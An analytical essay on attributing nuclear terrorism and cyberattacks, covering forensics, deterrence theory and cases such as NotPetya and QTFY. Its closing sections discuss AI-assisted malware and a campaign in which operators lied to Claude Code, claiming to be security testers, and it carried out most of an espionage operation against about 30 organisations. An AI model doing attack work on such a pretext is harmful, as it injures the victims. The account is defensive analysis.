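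Even if Lieber and Press are too confident, their conclusion may hold, because the threatened punishment is so severe. In the invented missile case from the first section, the attacker gains 10 from the attack and loses 100 if there is a response. If investigators identify the terrorists 97% of the time but then find the sponsor only half the time, the chance of tracing the sponsor is about 49%. If a response then follows 90% of the time, the sponsor's expected loss is about 44, far more than the gain, and the threat deters. If doubts about the evidence cut the chance of a response to 20%, the expected loss is 9.7, slightly less than the gain, and the threat fails. The argument therefore depends more on whether a president would act on a strong suspicion than on the 97% figure.

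### Should careless states be punished?

American officials have at times suggested that they would retaliate for negligence as well as for sponsorship. In February 2008 Stephen Hadley, President Bush's national security adviser, spoke of responding with overwhelming force, then said that the United States would hold any state fully accountable for "supporting or enabling" terrorists who sought weapons of mass destruction. Joseph Biden, then a senator, had written a year earlier that accountability should reach countries that wilfully neglected to secure their weapons. *Deterrence of Nuclear Terror* (2011) proposes a formal "negligence doctrine", under which the United States would retaliate against the state whose material the terrorists had used. The doctrine is attractive because a state has territory and assets to threaten, while the terrorists may be out of reach.

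Levi thinks this threat would make an attack more likely. Russia and Pakistan, the two countries whose security worried him most, already faced terrorists at home, and a bomb in Moscow or Islamabad would hurt them far more than any plausible American reprisal for a bomb in Washington. The threat would give them little extra reason to prevent theft, and nobody would believe that the United States would attack Russia over one. But it would give them a reason to keep American experts away from their nuclear sites, since whatever the experts learned there could later help to identify the country as a target.

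His most important argument concerns the days after a theft, when a government has to decide whether to tell anyone. Let *a* be the chance of an attack if it stays silent, *b* the lower chance if it asks for help, and *q* the chance that investigators would trace the material without its confession. If the United States always punishes the source, silence carries an expected punishment proportional to *qa*. Confession makes tracing certain, so it carries one proportional to *b*. The government is better off confessing only if

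$$b < qa$$

If *q* is 0.3, foreign help would have to cut the chance of an attack by more than 70% before it was worth asking for. If *q* is 0.9, a cut of just over 10% would be enough. This leaves out other reasons to confess, such as fear that the bomb will go off at home. Levi proposes promising in advance not to punish a government for a theft it reports. Allies have to make the same promise, because Russia would still have a reason to hide a theft if France might punish it. Governments could still hold careless states to account in ordinary times, for example by making arms sales to Pakistan conditional on better security.

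He makes an exception for North Korea, the one nuclear state whose leaders he thought might sell a weapon if they did not fear retaliation. He would threaten to respond whether or not they had authorised the transfer, because otherwise they could claim the weapon was stolen and nobody could disprove it. He argues that the United States should act on compelling but imperfect evidence, and keep the response conventional and short of regime change. North Korea's leaders would then still have something to lose, and a reason to help find any other bombs they had passed on.

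Levi treated North Korea differently because he thought *q* was high there. International inspectors had spent years at its main reactor site, and the United States had probably collected samples. His confidence is less justified now. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2009 and showed visiting American scientists a uranium enrichment plant in 2010. It now has a second kind of bomb material, and outsiders know much less about it. If *q* has fallen, more of the case against threatening Russia and Pakistan applies to North Korea too.

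*Uncertain Justice for Nuclear Terror* (2007) recommends leaving the declared policy vague because the possible cases vary so much. Vagueness might well worry a government that was thinking of sponsoring an attack. But it would also worry a government that had just discovered its nuclear material was missing, and Levi wants that government to report the loss.

### The Vela flash

Investigators cannot always agree on whether there was a nuclear explosion. On 22 September 1979 an American Vela satellite, built to spot nuclear tests, recorded a double flash somewhere off South Africa. A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere flashes twice because its shock wave briefly hides the fireball. Vela satellites had recorded 41 earlier double flashes, all from known nuclear tests, according to *Double Flash* (Krzyzaniak, 2019). President Carter wrote in his diary that night that the flash was "either South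 Africa, Israel using a ship at sea, or nothing".

*New Evidence on 22 September 1979 Vela Event* (Burr and Cohen, 2016) draws on declassified papers to give good reasons for doubt. The satellite was more than two years past its design life, and the signal had some odd features. Aircraft searching for fallout found none, seismic records did not help, and a report of fallout in New Zealand rainwater was a false alarm. A CIA-sponsored panel of scientists nevertheless found the signal consistent with a nuclear explosion. A White House panel under Jack Ruina, an engineering professor at MIT, concluded that it was probably something else, perhaps a small meteoroid hitting the satellite. Richard Garwin, a physicist on Ruina's panel, had earlier offered two-to-one odds in favour of a bomb, and nobody has established why he changed his mind.

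The White House also had a motive for preferring the meteoroid explanation. Confirming an Israeli test could have forced Carter to impose sanctions on Israel and might have wrecked the six-month-old peace treaty between Egypt and Israel. A senior official at the Defense Intelligence Agency called the panel's report a "whitewash". He cited underwater sounds that the Naval Research Laboratory had traced to the area of the Prince Edward Islands, south-east of Africa. By February 1980 Carter was writing of a growing belief among his scientists that Israel had tested a bomb.

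Later work has mostly favoured a nuclear test as the explanation. Wright and De Geer argued in 2017 that a meteoroid was much less likely than the panel had supposed. De Geer and Wright (2018), in *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident*, added that iodine-131 found in the thyroids of some Australian sheep was consistent with fallout from a small explosion in the southern Indian Ocean. *The Vela Incident*, a Space.com article, describes a 2022 study of satellite data that found a disturbance in the ozone layer shortly after the flash. The article also quotes a member of Ruina's panel who in 2019 still put the chance of a nuclear event "as close to zero as it gets". A test now looks like the better explanation. Israel is the leading suspect, possibly with South African help, but the public evidence for that is circumstantial, and no government has been punished.

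### Ruthenium over Europe

In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive fission product, at levels too low to harm anyone. Olivier Masson, a French radiation scientist, and a large group of colleagues pooled more than 1,300 measurements from the affected countries and published their analysis in 2019. Using the pattern of concentrations and weather data, they traced the release to the southern Urals, where Russia has its Mayak reprocessing plant.

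A damaged reactor would have released many other fission products, but the ruthenium came almost alone, which suggested an accident late in reprocessing. Ruthenium-103 decays much faster than ruthenium-106, and their ratio showed that the fuel had left its reactor only about two years earlier. Plants normally let fuel cool for longer before reprocessing it. One possible reason to hurry was to make a very strong cerium-144 source, and an Italian physics laboratory had ordered one from Mayak.

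Russia's own weather service reported high readings near the plant. Rosatom, the state company that runs it, denied any release, and a Russian inquiry suggested a falling satellite, although the International Atomic Energy Agency knew of no satellite that fitted. Masson and his colleagues had abundant samples, dozens of independent laboratories and a state-owned plant as the obvious source, advantages that investigators lack in most smuggling cases. Russia still denied the release and faced no serious penalty. The release was almost certainly an accident, so it is little evidence about deterring attacks, but it shows that a government can reject an attribution that most specialists accept without suffering much for it.

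### The anthrax letters

Microbiologists faced the same gap between source and culprit in 2001, when somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 fell ill. Geneticists soon identified the Ames strain, which many laboratories used for research. When microbiologists grew the spores, a few colonies looked unusual, and the FBI's scientists developed tests for four of the mutations that caused this. They checked more than 1,000 Ames samples collected from laboratories. Eight had all four mutations, and records linked all eight to one flask, RMR-1029, at the army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland.

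More than 100 people had access to the flask or to material from it. The FBI relied on ordinary detective work to single out Bruce Ivins, who looked after the flask. Its evidence included his late nights alone in the laboratory. Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no jury weighed the evidence. The government had earlier cast suspicion on another scientist, Steven Hatfill, and agreed in 2008 to pay him millions of dollars.

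In 2011 a National Research Council committee reviewed the science and concluded that it could not, by itself, establish where the anthrax came from. The same mutations might have arisen separately in another culture, so the link to the flask was weaker than the Justice Department had claimed. The investigators had also relied on laboratories to submit honest samples of their own stocks, and the FBI accused Ivins of submitting a misleading one. A nuclear investigator who asks a suspect country to check its own library likewise depends on that country's honesty.

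### The American programme

In January 2021, on the last full day of his first term, President Trump issued a memorandum promising to trace any nuclear attack to the "state, terrorist group, or non-state sponsor" behind it. The memorandum also moved several of the Department of Homeland Security's forensic duties to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American nuclear weapons.

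The National Academies found in 2021 that the science had advanced since 2010, but that most parts of the programme behind the promise lacked resources and its capabilities would decline without steady support from the White House and Congress. Funding had risen until 2016. The five-year plan due in October 2019 had still not appeared by April 2021. In 2015 Homeland Security had stopped recruiting students to a fellowship that trained new specialists, saying it had met its target, although specialists who retired would still need replacing. Agencies were willing to pay for individual analyses but not for the laboratories that made them possible, as a former head of the NNSA's forensics programme had pointed out.

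The committee also worried about how the parts would work together in an emergency. Officials told it several times that the walls between classified databases "would come down" after an attack. The committee thought this a mistake and recommended practising with dummy data. It also wanted exercises held without advance notice and involving real decision-makers, and it wanted the larger ones publicised.

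The signs since then are mixed. In February 2025 the administration dismissed several hundred NNSA staff, then took most of them back within days. In October it put about 1,400 on unpaid leave during a government shutdown. Contractors run the laboratories that would analyse the debris, so these episodes are poor evidence about the science. In 2026 one of those laboratories, PNNL, was still helping to run the largest international exercise so far. But the committee was less concerned about the laboratories than about coordination and steady funding, and the disruption in 2025 can't have helped with those.

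### Has attribution deterred anyone?

Nobody has ever carried out an unclaimed nuclear attack, so any deterrent effect of nuclear attribution has to be inferred from theory and from other kinds of attack. The Wilson Quarterly, summarising Lieber and Press, credits the risks of sponsoring nuclear terrorism with having deterred it for more than six decades. Those risks may have done so, but Lieber and Press also point out that a sponsoring government would be giving enormous power to people it could not control, who might choose a different target or reveal where the bomb came from. If that is enough to deter every government, there would have been no attacks even without nuclear forensics.

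Old intelligence assessments do not settle the matter either. In the 1960s some Americans feared that communists backed by Beijing would smuggle a bomb into the United States. Leah reports that American analysts concluded China was unlikely to try, because it would expect devastating retaliation. This is evidence of what Americans thought China believed, but evidence of China's actual beliefs would be much more useful.

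Specialists disagree about how officials should talk about nuclear attribution. Lieber and Press, in the Belfer Center's *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, want officials to stop complaining in public about gaps in nuclear forensics, because the complaints encourage enemies to think that an anonymous attack might work. Levi is wary of boasting, because voters who believe their government can name the culprit at once will press the president to retaliate before the evidence is in.

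He would rather build a reputation by tracing smuggled material and publishing the results each time, but he admits that repeated failure would damage American credibility. The source of the Bulgarian powder has still not been named, so the record so far would do little to deter anyone.

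## How are cyberattacks traced to the people and states behind them?

Investigators have been tracing computer intrusions for decades, whereas nobody has had to trace a nuclear bomb after an attack. According to Egloff and Smeets's *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* (2021), states have become better at attribution, and investigators have found a culprit for much of the significant cyber activity.

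An investigation usually starts with a small sign of trouble, such as an unfamiliar program or a connection to an address that another victim has reported. Investigators then look for several kinds of evidence, because most single clues are weak or easy to fake.

### What intruders leave behind

Intruders need computers to send commands and collect stolen files. Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, point out that what investigators can learn depends on how the intruders got these machines. A hijacked computer leads first to another victim. A rented server is more useful because the hosting company may have registration details and logs. A server the intruders own may show where they work. Many groups reuse servers and web addresses to save effort, which helps investigators link one intrusion to another. This evidence mostly identifies machines rather than people, but a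 careless registration can expose the operator.

In 2014 Nathaniel Hartley, a researcher at the security company CrowdStrike, traced an intruder who called himself "cpyy" to a Chinese army unit. Registration records tied the nickname to a man named Chen Ping, whose online photo album had a folder called "office" with pictures of military hats and parts of a building. Hartley used the pictures to identify the location as the Shanghai headquarters of Unit 61486. Rid and Buchanan found the evidence convincing, but staff at the security companies FireEye and Kaspersky were more sceptical of this kind of research into individuals.

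Malware (software written to do harm) can also link attacks, because programmers reuse code. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges and came to light in 2010, shared important modules with a spying program called Duqu. Hardly anybody else had that code, so researchers were reasonably sure that the same people wrote both programs. A match in widely available code is much weaker evidence, and AI tools that write fresh code may make matches rarer. Even a good match identifies only the code's author, who may not have carried out the attack. FireEye, for example, found suppliers that gave the same software to several hacking groups.

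Language and working hours suggest where the operators live. In 2014 American prosecutors charged five officers of Unit 61398, the Chinese army unit that Mandiant had named the year before. According to the indictment, the officers' control servers went quiet at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends, in line with office hours in Shanghai. Singapore and Perth keep the same time, so the hours alone would not have proved much. Kaspersky found that a spying program called Careto contained Spanish slang that few non-native speakers would know. Such slang is better evidence than a keyboard setting, but Spanish is spoken in many countries. Rid and Buchanan warn that a sophisticated attacker can easily fake both language and working hours.

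The choice of victims is often the first hint of who is behind an attack. People who steal credit card numbers are probably ordinary criminals. One spying program searched its victims' files for "NATO" and "EU Energy Dialogue", which suggests an intelligence agency but not which one, since several governments might want the same files.

To identify a sponsor with much confidence, investigators usually need evidence from beyond the victim's network. In 1998 American officials discovered that somebody was stealing files from the Pentagon, NASA and several universities, a campaign they called Moonlight Maze. The evidence on the computers overwhelmed the FBI at first. A military task force then added intercepted communications and human informants, and checked old overhead images of suspected buildings for recently installed communications equipment. This wider search traced the campaign to the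 Russian government with reasonable certainty. Rid and Buchanan conclude that states with capable intelligence agencies have a large advantage over private companies, because an intercepted phone call might reveal a motive, which malware rarely does. The best evidence may come from inside the attacker's networks, as it apparently did in the Sony case, but governments prefer to keep such evidence secret.

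Financial records can also identify the sponsor, and prosecutors can use them in public. In March 2025 the United States charged employees of i-Soon, a Chinese hacking company, and two officers of China's Ministry of Public Security. The Justice Department said i-Soon billed government bureaus about $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. Such a payment ties the operator to a customer far more directly than any feature of the code. The Justice Department acknowledged that the ten defendants were still at large, so no defence lawyer had challenged the evidence. Courts can also order companies to hand over account records, which now include AI companies' logs of what customers asked their models to do.

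### Clusters and confidence

To attribute an intrusion, investigators usually first link it to others that share tools, infrastructure and habits, a practice called clustering. They give the group behind the cluster a label, such as APT1, and can follow it for years without knowing who its members are. If one member then makes a mistake in one intrusion, such as using an old personal email address, investigators may be able to identify the group behind the whole cluster.

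Analysts may draw the boundaries of a cluster differently because their companies use different methods and see different victims. Rid and Buchanan found that one analyst's large campaign may be another's two small ones. The NSA (2025), the American signals intelligence agency, and its partners wrote in an advisory on Chinese hackers in telephone networks that the activity "partially overlaps" with what security companies call Salt Typhoon. If analysts assign an intrusion to the wrong group, they also link it to that group's presumed sponsor.

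Clustering is particularly weak against impostors. In an invented example, an analyst initially gives a 9% chance that a known group, X, carried out an intrusion, a 1% chance that an impostor copied X, and a 90% chance that an unrelated group did it. The intrusion turns out to match X's servers, code and working hours, a combination that is 200 times as likely if X or its impostor was responsible as it is if an unrelated group was. The relative weights for X, the impostor and the unrelated groups become 9, 1 and 0.45, so the probability of X rises to 86% and that of the impostor to nearly 10%. More matches of the same kind would rule out the unrelated groups but could never raise X above 90%, because a good impostor would reproduce those too. As with stolen plutonium, the analyst needs a different kind of evidence, such as a detail that an impostor would get wrong or intelligence about who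 gave the orders.

Rid and Buchanan want governments and companies to state such doubts openly, using words that stand for a range of probabilities. In British intelligence assessments, "almost certain" means a probability of about 95% or more. American analysts are also supposed to separate the probability of a conclusion from their confidence in it, which reflects the quality of their sources. They might think Russia was likely behind an attack but have low confidence in that judgement because it rests on a single informant. Investigators also tend to be less certain at each successive level. They may know exactly how the intruders got in, be fairly sure which group the intruders belonged to, and have little more than an informed guess about who sent them.

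### How much the stakes matter

Rid and Buchanan argue that tracing a cyberattack to its source is a matter of degree and that "attribution is what states make of it". The common view when they wrote was that attribution was a technical problem that investigators either solved or failed to solve. A company that finds a harmless-looking intrusion may close the hole and move on. A government facing serious damage will assign its best analysts, redirect its spies and perhaps use its political influence to persuade allies. The result depends on the skill and time available and on how careful the attacker was, and governments decide when the evidence is good enough to act on.

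Much of this account is hard to dispute, but its evidence is selective. Most of the cases Rid and Buchanan use come from published company reports, and companies publish their successes. They note that the most convincing evidence usually came from an operator's mistake. Attackers who made no mistakes would rarely appear in such reports, so the cases can't show how often attribution fails. High stakes can also distort judgement. Rid and Buchanan imagine Saudi investigators who find that a few local Shia activists carried out an attack, and who then assume, without enough evidence, that Iran directed them.

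In *Tipping the Scales*, Lindsay (2015) argues that the most damaging attacks are also the easiest to trace. An attacker who wants to do serious harm to a well-defended target needs more preparation and more time inside the network, and each extra step is another chance to leave a clue. The victim of a serious attack will also spend more on finding the culprit and be more willing to retaliate. Lindsay uses this to explain why minor anonymous attacks are common and major ones are rare. On his account, the frequency of minor attacks is poor evidence that deterrence would fail against a major one.

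Extra steps can make a revealing mistake much more likely. If each step independently carries a 1% chance of such a mistake, an operation of 20 steps has an 82% chance of avoiding any ($0.99^{20}$), while one of 300 steps has a 5% chance. The real difference is likely to be smaller, because large organisations have experienced staff and fixed procedures and so probably make fewer mistakes per step.

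Stuxnet partly supports Lindsay's argument, because its developers needed detailed knowledge of the centrifuges at Natanz and almost certainly needed some of the same model to test it on. Very few governments could have managed that, so the list of suspects was short. However, the earliest version had appeared by November 2005, years before anybody recognised what it was, and the Iranians had blamed their broken centrifuges on faulty parts, according to Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* (2018). A victim who doesn't notice an attack has no reason to look for the attacker. Lindsay's argument also assumes that doing damage takes a lot of work, but malware that spreads by itself can do damage far out of proportion to the work that went into it.

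### Sony, NotPetya and the Winter Olympics

The table gives the time from each attack to the first public accusation by the American government. In the last row, the time is measured from the earliest activity the FBI has described, because that operation was a long series of intrusions.

| Attack | Date | American government names a culprit | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sony Pictures | 24 November 2014 | 19 December 2014 (North Korea) | 25 days |
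| NotPetya | 27 June 2017 | 15 February 2018 (Russian military) | 233 days |
| Winter Olympics | 9 February 2018 | 19 October 2020 (Russian military intelligence) | 2 years and 8 months |
| QScan and QTRouter | From May 2018 | 26 August 2026 (a Chinese contractor) | 8 years and 3 months |

In the Sony case, the FBI's initial public evidence was that the malware shared code and methods of deleting data with programs the bureau had already linked to North Korea, and contained internet addresses that had been in contact with North Korean ones. Sceptics reasonably replied that anybody could have copied the code. In January 2015 the FBI's director added that the hackers had sometimes forgotten to disguise their connections, which then came from addresses that only North Koreans used. In 2018, almost four years after the government had named North Korea as the sponsor, prosecutors charged a programmer,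 Park Jin Hyok, and gave much more detail.

NotPetya began in Ukraine, where it spread through an update to a popular accounting program. Within hours it was disrupting companies around the world, and it caused billions of dollars of damage. It demanded a ransom like ordinary criminal malware, but paying could not restore the files, which suggested that the demand was a pretence. Ukraine's security service blamed Russia within days. The British and American governments did so the following February, and Australia, Canada, Denmark and New Zealand joined them within a week. Britain judged that the Russian military was "almost certainly" responsible.

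The date of an announcement is a poor guide to when investigators knew who was responsible, so these cases count less against Lindsay than they first seem to. NotPetya did far more damage than the attack on Sony, yet the American government took about nine times as long to name a culprit. But the *Washington Post* reported that the CIA had attributed NotPetya to Russian military intelligence, with high confidence, by November 2017. Some of the remaining delay was probably the time it took to agree a joint announcement. A government that already knows the culprit can also choose when to announce it, though victims and allies may want the name quickly.

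A cyberattack shut down the website and wireless internet of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, during the opening ceremony. The malware resembled the work of several groups, and some of the strongest clues pointed to North Korea. Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU, had also routed the attack through North Korean IP addresses to deflect blame, according to *Deterrence in Cyberspace* (2019). This false flag, or evidence planted to make another party look guilty, was plausible because North Korea had attacked South Korean networks before.

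The apparent deception failed because one of the clues didn't fit the rest of the malware. Programs often contain a record of the tools used to build them, and the record in this one was identical to the record in a known North Korean program. Researchers at Kaspersky compared it with the rest of the malware and found that the listed tools could not have produced the program. Somebody had copied the record from elsewhere, probably to mislead investigators. The researchers published their findings within a month of the attack.

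Exposing the forgery removed one piece of evidence against North Korea but did not identify the forger. To do that, investigators had to use evidence the attackers had disguised less carefully. Michael Matonis, a FireEye researcher, traced the servers behind the malicious emails that preceded the attack to a web address that hackers had used against American election officials in 2016. Investigators had already tied that operation to the GRU. Russia also had a motive, because the Olympic authorities had barred its national team over doping. About two weeks after the opening ceremony, American officials speaking anonymously blamed the GRU. In October 2020, prosecutors charged six GRU officers over the Olympic attack, NotPetya and other operations.

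*Wave your false flags!* (Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade, 2016) described earlier cases in which capable groups had deliberately planted misleading evidence. Digital evidence is easier to fake than nuclear evidence, because anyone can copy a line of code perfectly, whereas faking plutonium from a particular reactor would require plutonium. A false flag still has to be consistent with everything else investigators can find, including evidence the attacker doesn't know about. Only failed false flags become public, so nobody can say how many have worked.

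### Contractors and their customers

On 26 August 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced that it had seized the web domains behind two Chinese hacking systems, QScan and QTRouter. A group called QTFY, employed by the Nanjing Xinjiuwei Network Technology Company, had built and run the systems. The department listed NASA, the Federal Reserve, the US Senate and itself among the victims.

QScan searched the internet for vulnerable computers and could attack them automatically. On one day in 2024, it handled more than two million tasks. QTRouter hid where an attack came from by passing it through other people's devices, such as home routers and security cameras. QTFY's botnet, a network of hijacked devices under common control, included devices in more than 130 countries. Greig (2026) reports in *US takes down alleged Chinese hacking tools* that some attacks therefore appeared to come from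 the victim's own area. QScan and QTRouter both had the seized domains written into their software, so the seizure disabled both systems.

The group came under suspicion early despite its disguise. The FBI had been investigating QTFY's infrastructure since 2018, and it traced a 2019 attack on NASA to locations and email addresses in China. Victims sent complaints to a Gmail account bearing the group's name. A healthcare organisation wrote "Attacking healthcare in a pandemic is just wrong" in August 2020.

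*China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a joint advisory from the FBI, NSA and Cyber National Mission Force, reports that Xinjiuwei did business with units of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. QTFY's members included former soldiers who used their contacts to win contracts. Traces left by users' software indicated that government staff in four parts of China had used QTRouter themselves. This is good evidence that the Chinese state was a customer and sometimes an operator. China denies the allegations, according to Tech Times UK's *Chinese Hacking Platforms Targeted NASA, Hospitals and Power Companies* (2026).

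It is harder to say who ordered a particular attack. The advisory's timeline gives dates and targets from May 2018, when QTFY scanned the Department of Energy, to June 2026, when it scanned an American election system, but does not match each attack with a customer. Group members also traded hacking tools and access to victims' networks with freelancers, and Greig reports that QTFY had customers outside the government. So even if an investigator traces an intrusion to QTFY, a spy agency, the army or a private buyer may have ordered it, or the group may have been looking for something to sell. The government's own wording varies slightly, with the Justice Department calling QTFY "state-sponsored" while the advisory generally uses "China-linked".

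According to the Justice Department, the company i-Soon sometimes hacked targets at a ministry's request. At other times it hacked them on its own initiative, then offered the stolen data to government bureaus. A ministry that buys such data rewards the theft without having ordered it. Better forensics would not settle whether a government that regularly buys stolen data should receive the same penalty as one that orders the hacking.

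Hiring contractors can also lead analysts to group cyberattacks incorrectly. Operations by two agencies may look like the work of one group if both hired the same company, because the operations share tools. An agency that hires two companies may have operations that look unrelated. The ministry's Unit 0718 had dealings with both Xinjiuwei and a Sichuan company that the American government associates with Salt Typhoon.

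Fronts mislead investigators about who is behind an attack. The US Justice Department seized four websites that claimed credit for hacks, including one called Handala-Hack, and linked them to Iran's intelligence ministry. A reader of such a site would think independent activists ran it. Doubt about who is responsible can help the attacker, as it did in the Titan Rain thefts of US military and NASA files in the early 2000s. Experts suspected the Chinese government, but Kellogg Insight notes that the thieves could have been Chinese civilians acting alone, or another country imitating them, and the United States did not retaliate.

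Contractors also create evidence that a secret military unit might not. They register as companies, bid for contracts, send invoices and employ people who may develop grievances against them. In 2024 somebody leaked a large collection of i-Soon's internal documents, including records of its government clients. Companies also buy commercial services that a more cautious agency might avoid. Uren (2026) reports in *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting* that QTFY paid for corporate subscriptions to one such service to carry its traffic back to China.

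Even so, these operations can run for a long time before anybody stops them. Uren counts QTFY's as the third Chinese botnet the United States has disrupted since December 2023. The first had run for almost two years. The second, which the Justice Department also linked to a Chinese technology company, had run for more than four years and included over 200,000 devices when the department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet* announced its end. QTFY operated for at least eight years, and the FBI was investigating it for most of that time. The delay therefore came less from finding a suspect than from establishing who QTFY's customers were and deciding when to act.

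## What do AI tools change about tracing a cyberattack?

Investigators trace hackers largely through their habits and mistakes, and AI tools affect both. A group that can produce a new program in an afternoon has less reason to reuse an old one. If an AI agent does most of the work during an intrusion, its operators have fewer chances to make revealing mistakes. But AI also creates new evidence, because the company that runs a model may log every request, and agents often write detailed notes of their actions. In all the cases below, people chose the targets or deliberately started the attack. Who is responsible when nobody meant an agent to attack, as with the intrusion into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, is a separate question.

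Malware that uses AI still seldom reaches victims. *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, covers 405 samples linked to AI, including some that merely borrowed an AI product's name. Only 12 were found on computers the company protects. Most of the samples were demonstrations, security tests or researchers' submissions. The count probably misses malware from careful groups, whose AI-assisted code may look like anyone else's.

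### Seven programs from one group

Around October 2025, researchers at the security company Bitdefender noticed an infection at a Central Asian government body involved in economic decisions. Over months of searching, they found seven families of malware for controlling other people's computers, all part of an operation that had run for most of a year. *SilkParasite* (Zugec, 2026) summarises the investigation and uses that name for the cluster. The seven families used four programming languages between them, and five had never been described before. The operators changed encryption keys, server addresses and file names from one version to the next.

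Zugec thinks this much variety points to an organisation with several developers, who probably had some help from AI. Two of the families, NomadRAT and GoginRAT, use different languages but have much the same structure, as if somebody had built one design twice. That once meant doing most of the programming again, but an AI assistant makes it easy. GoginRAT also contained test code that programmers normally remove before release, and its encryption key was an obvious placeholder. A hurried human could have left both in, and Bitdefender has only medium confidence that AI helped with the code. The clearest sign of AI was that two of the documents the operators used to trick their victims were plainly machine-made.

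In *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting*, Uren (2026) expects cases like this to make clustering a lot harder. If a different security company had found each of the seven families at a different victim, analysts might well have recorded seven groups. Bitdefender could connect them because one family, DriveSilkRAT, had installed the other six. DriveSilkRAT received its commands through a shared Google Drive folder, in which the researchers could see about 65 infections (possibly fewer, since one computer could register twice). The code varied a great deal, but it reached the victims in the same way. AI has made new code easier to produce, but it is less clear that it has made servers and staff easier to obtain.

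Analysts could also make the opposite mistake and merge two unrelated groups. If both groups ask the same model for the same kind of program, they may get similar programs back, which an analyst could take as a sign of common authorship. The shared design of NomadRAT and GoginRAT is therefore weaker evidence of common authorship than it would have been ten years ago. That hardly matters in this case, because the delivery route also links them.

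The evidence for who sponsored SilkParasite is traditional. Another security company had already tied one of the older malware families to a Chinese spying group. Several internet addresses belonged to the network of the Chinese telecoms company China Unicom, and China has an obvious interest in Central Asian economic policy. Bitdefender also plotted 37 commands by time of day and inferred that the operators kept Chinese time. But Chinese groups are known for sharing tools, so Bitdefender did not name a specific group and expressed medium confidence in the link to China.

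Uren also argues that publishing a group's malware used to set the group back significantly, because defenders everywhere could then block the malware and the group had to build replacements. But he expects SilkParasite to recover fairly quickly. Exposure is often the only penalty that hackers suffer, so by making it less damaging, AI can weaken deterrence even when attribution succeeds.

### Skill is a weaker sign of a state

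Investigators have often inferred that a state was behind an attack because the attack was difficult to carry out, as with Stuxnet. This inference works only when few other groups could have done it. Suppose that eight state groups and five criminal groups can run a fast intrusion against many targets at once. If each is equally likely to be responsible for such an intrusion, the chance that a state group did it is 8 in 13, or 62%. If AI tools then raise the number of capable criminal groups to 40 while the number of capable state groups stays at eight, the chance falls to 8 in 48, or 17%. These numbers are invented, but the inference would weaken whenever AI helps criminals more than it helps states.

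In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that their employer, Anthropic, banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They used MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, to classify what each account had asked Anthropic's Claude models to do. The median account had used Claude for 16 techniques. Five years earlier, they write, a range that wide might have suggested a mature, well-resourced operation.

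They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on who the attacker appeared to be, how much the model had contributed and how much harm resulted or could have. The number of techniques an attacker used correlated only weakly with the score (0.27), and the attacker's technical skill correlated about as weakly with the rest of the score (0.28). Each correlation accounts for only 7 or 8% of the variation between accounts. The attacker with the maximum score of 100 had used 30 techniques, while several low-risk ones had used more. The top attacker stood out because it had built software around the model that let Claude carry out a long chain of steps with little supervision.

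The study measures risk, not state backing, and does not test how well skill predicts a sponsor. Its comparison with five years earlier is based on the judgement of experienced investigators, not on an older dataset. Guru and colleagues chose accounts they knew enough about to classify, so the sample probably leaves out attackers who disguised their purpose well. Even so, if the typical banned account covers 16 techniques, an investigator can conclude very little from seeing a wide range of techniques.

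Some signs of a state's resources should remain more reliable than the quality of the code. A language model cannot supply an informant inside the target, a tapped cable, or real centrifuges like the ones Stuxnet's developers almost certainly needed. Investigators who want to argue that only a government could have carried out an attack will probably have to rely more on this kind of evidence and less on the code.

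### What an AI company can see

A company that runs a model on its own servers can keep provider logs, which record what its customers asked the model to do. A victim usually sees a single intrusion, from inside its own network, while the provider may see every intrusion an account attempted, including those that failed, and the instructions people gave.

The best-known example is the attacker with the maximum score, which Anthropic labels GTG-1002. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how the company detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and spent the next ten days working out its extent, banning accounts and notifying victims. The operators used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A handful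 of the intrusions succeeded. Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, while people picked the targets and approved the important steps, perhaps four to six times in a campaign. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

This division of labour moves some of the evidence from the victim to the provider. At its peak Claude was making several requests a second, and an agent can work at any hour, so the activity on a victim's network reveals little about the operators' office hours. The timing of their approvals reveals much more, and the provider would have a record of it. The logs also contained direct evidence of intent. The operators had lied to Claude, saying that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences, and a victim would never have seen this. There was also evidence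 that they passed their access to other teams after an intrusion had succeeded.

Anthropic said it had "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible, but neither its announcement nor its full report explains why. Security researchers criticised the company for publishing no server addresses or other technical indicators that defenders could compare with their own records. According to CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan*, some also objected to the word "autonomous" because the campaign still needed a good deal of human work.

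Neither the scale of the campaign nor the tools it used can be the reason for blaming a state. The report argues that the software let a few people work on a scale usually associated with states, and the tools were mostly open-source programs that anybody can download. The evidence must lie elsewhere, perhaps in the account details or in information from governments. It may be very good, but outsiders cannot judge it and have to trust Anthropic, as they have to trust a country that traces nuclear material using a secret library of samples. The day after the announcement, the company corrected a statement that Claude had made thousands of requests per second; it had made thousands of requests, often several per second. A sceptical reader might have doubted the original figure, but only the company could check it.

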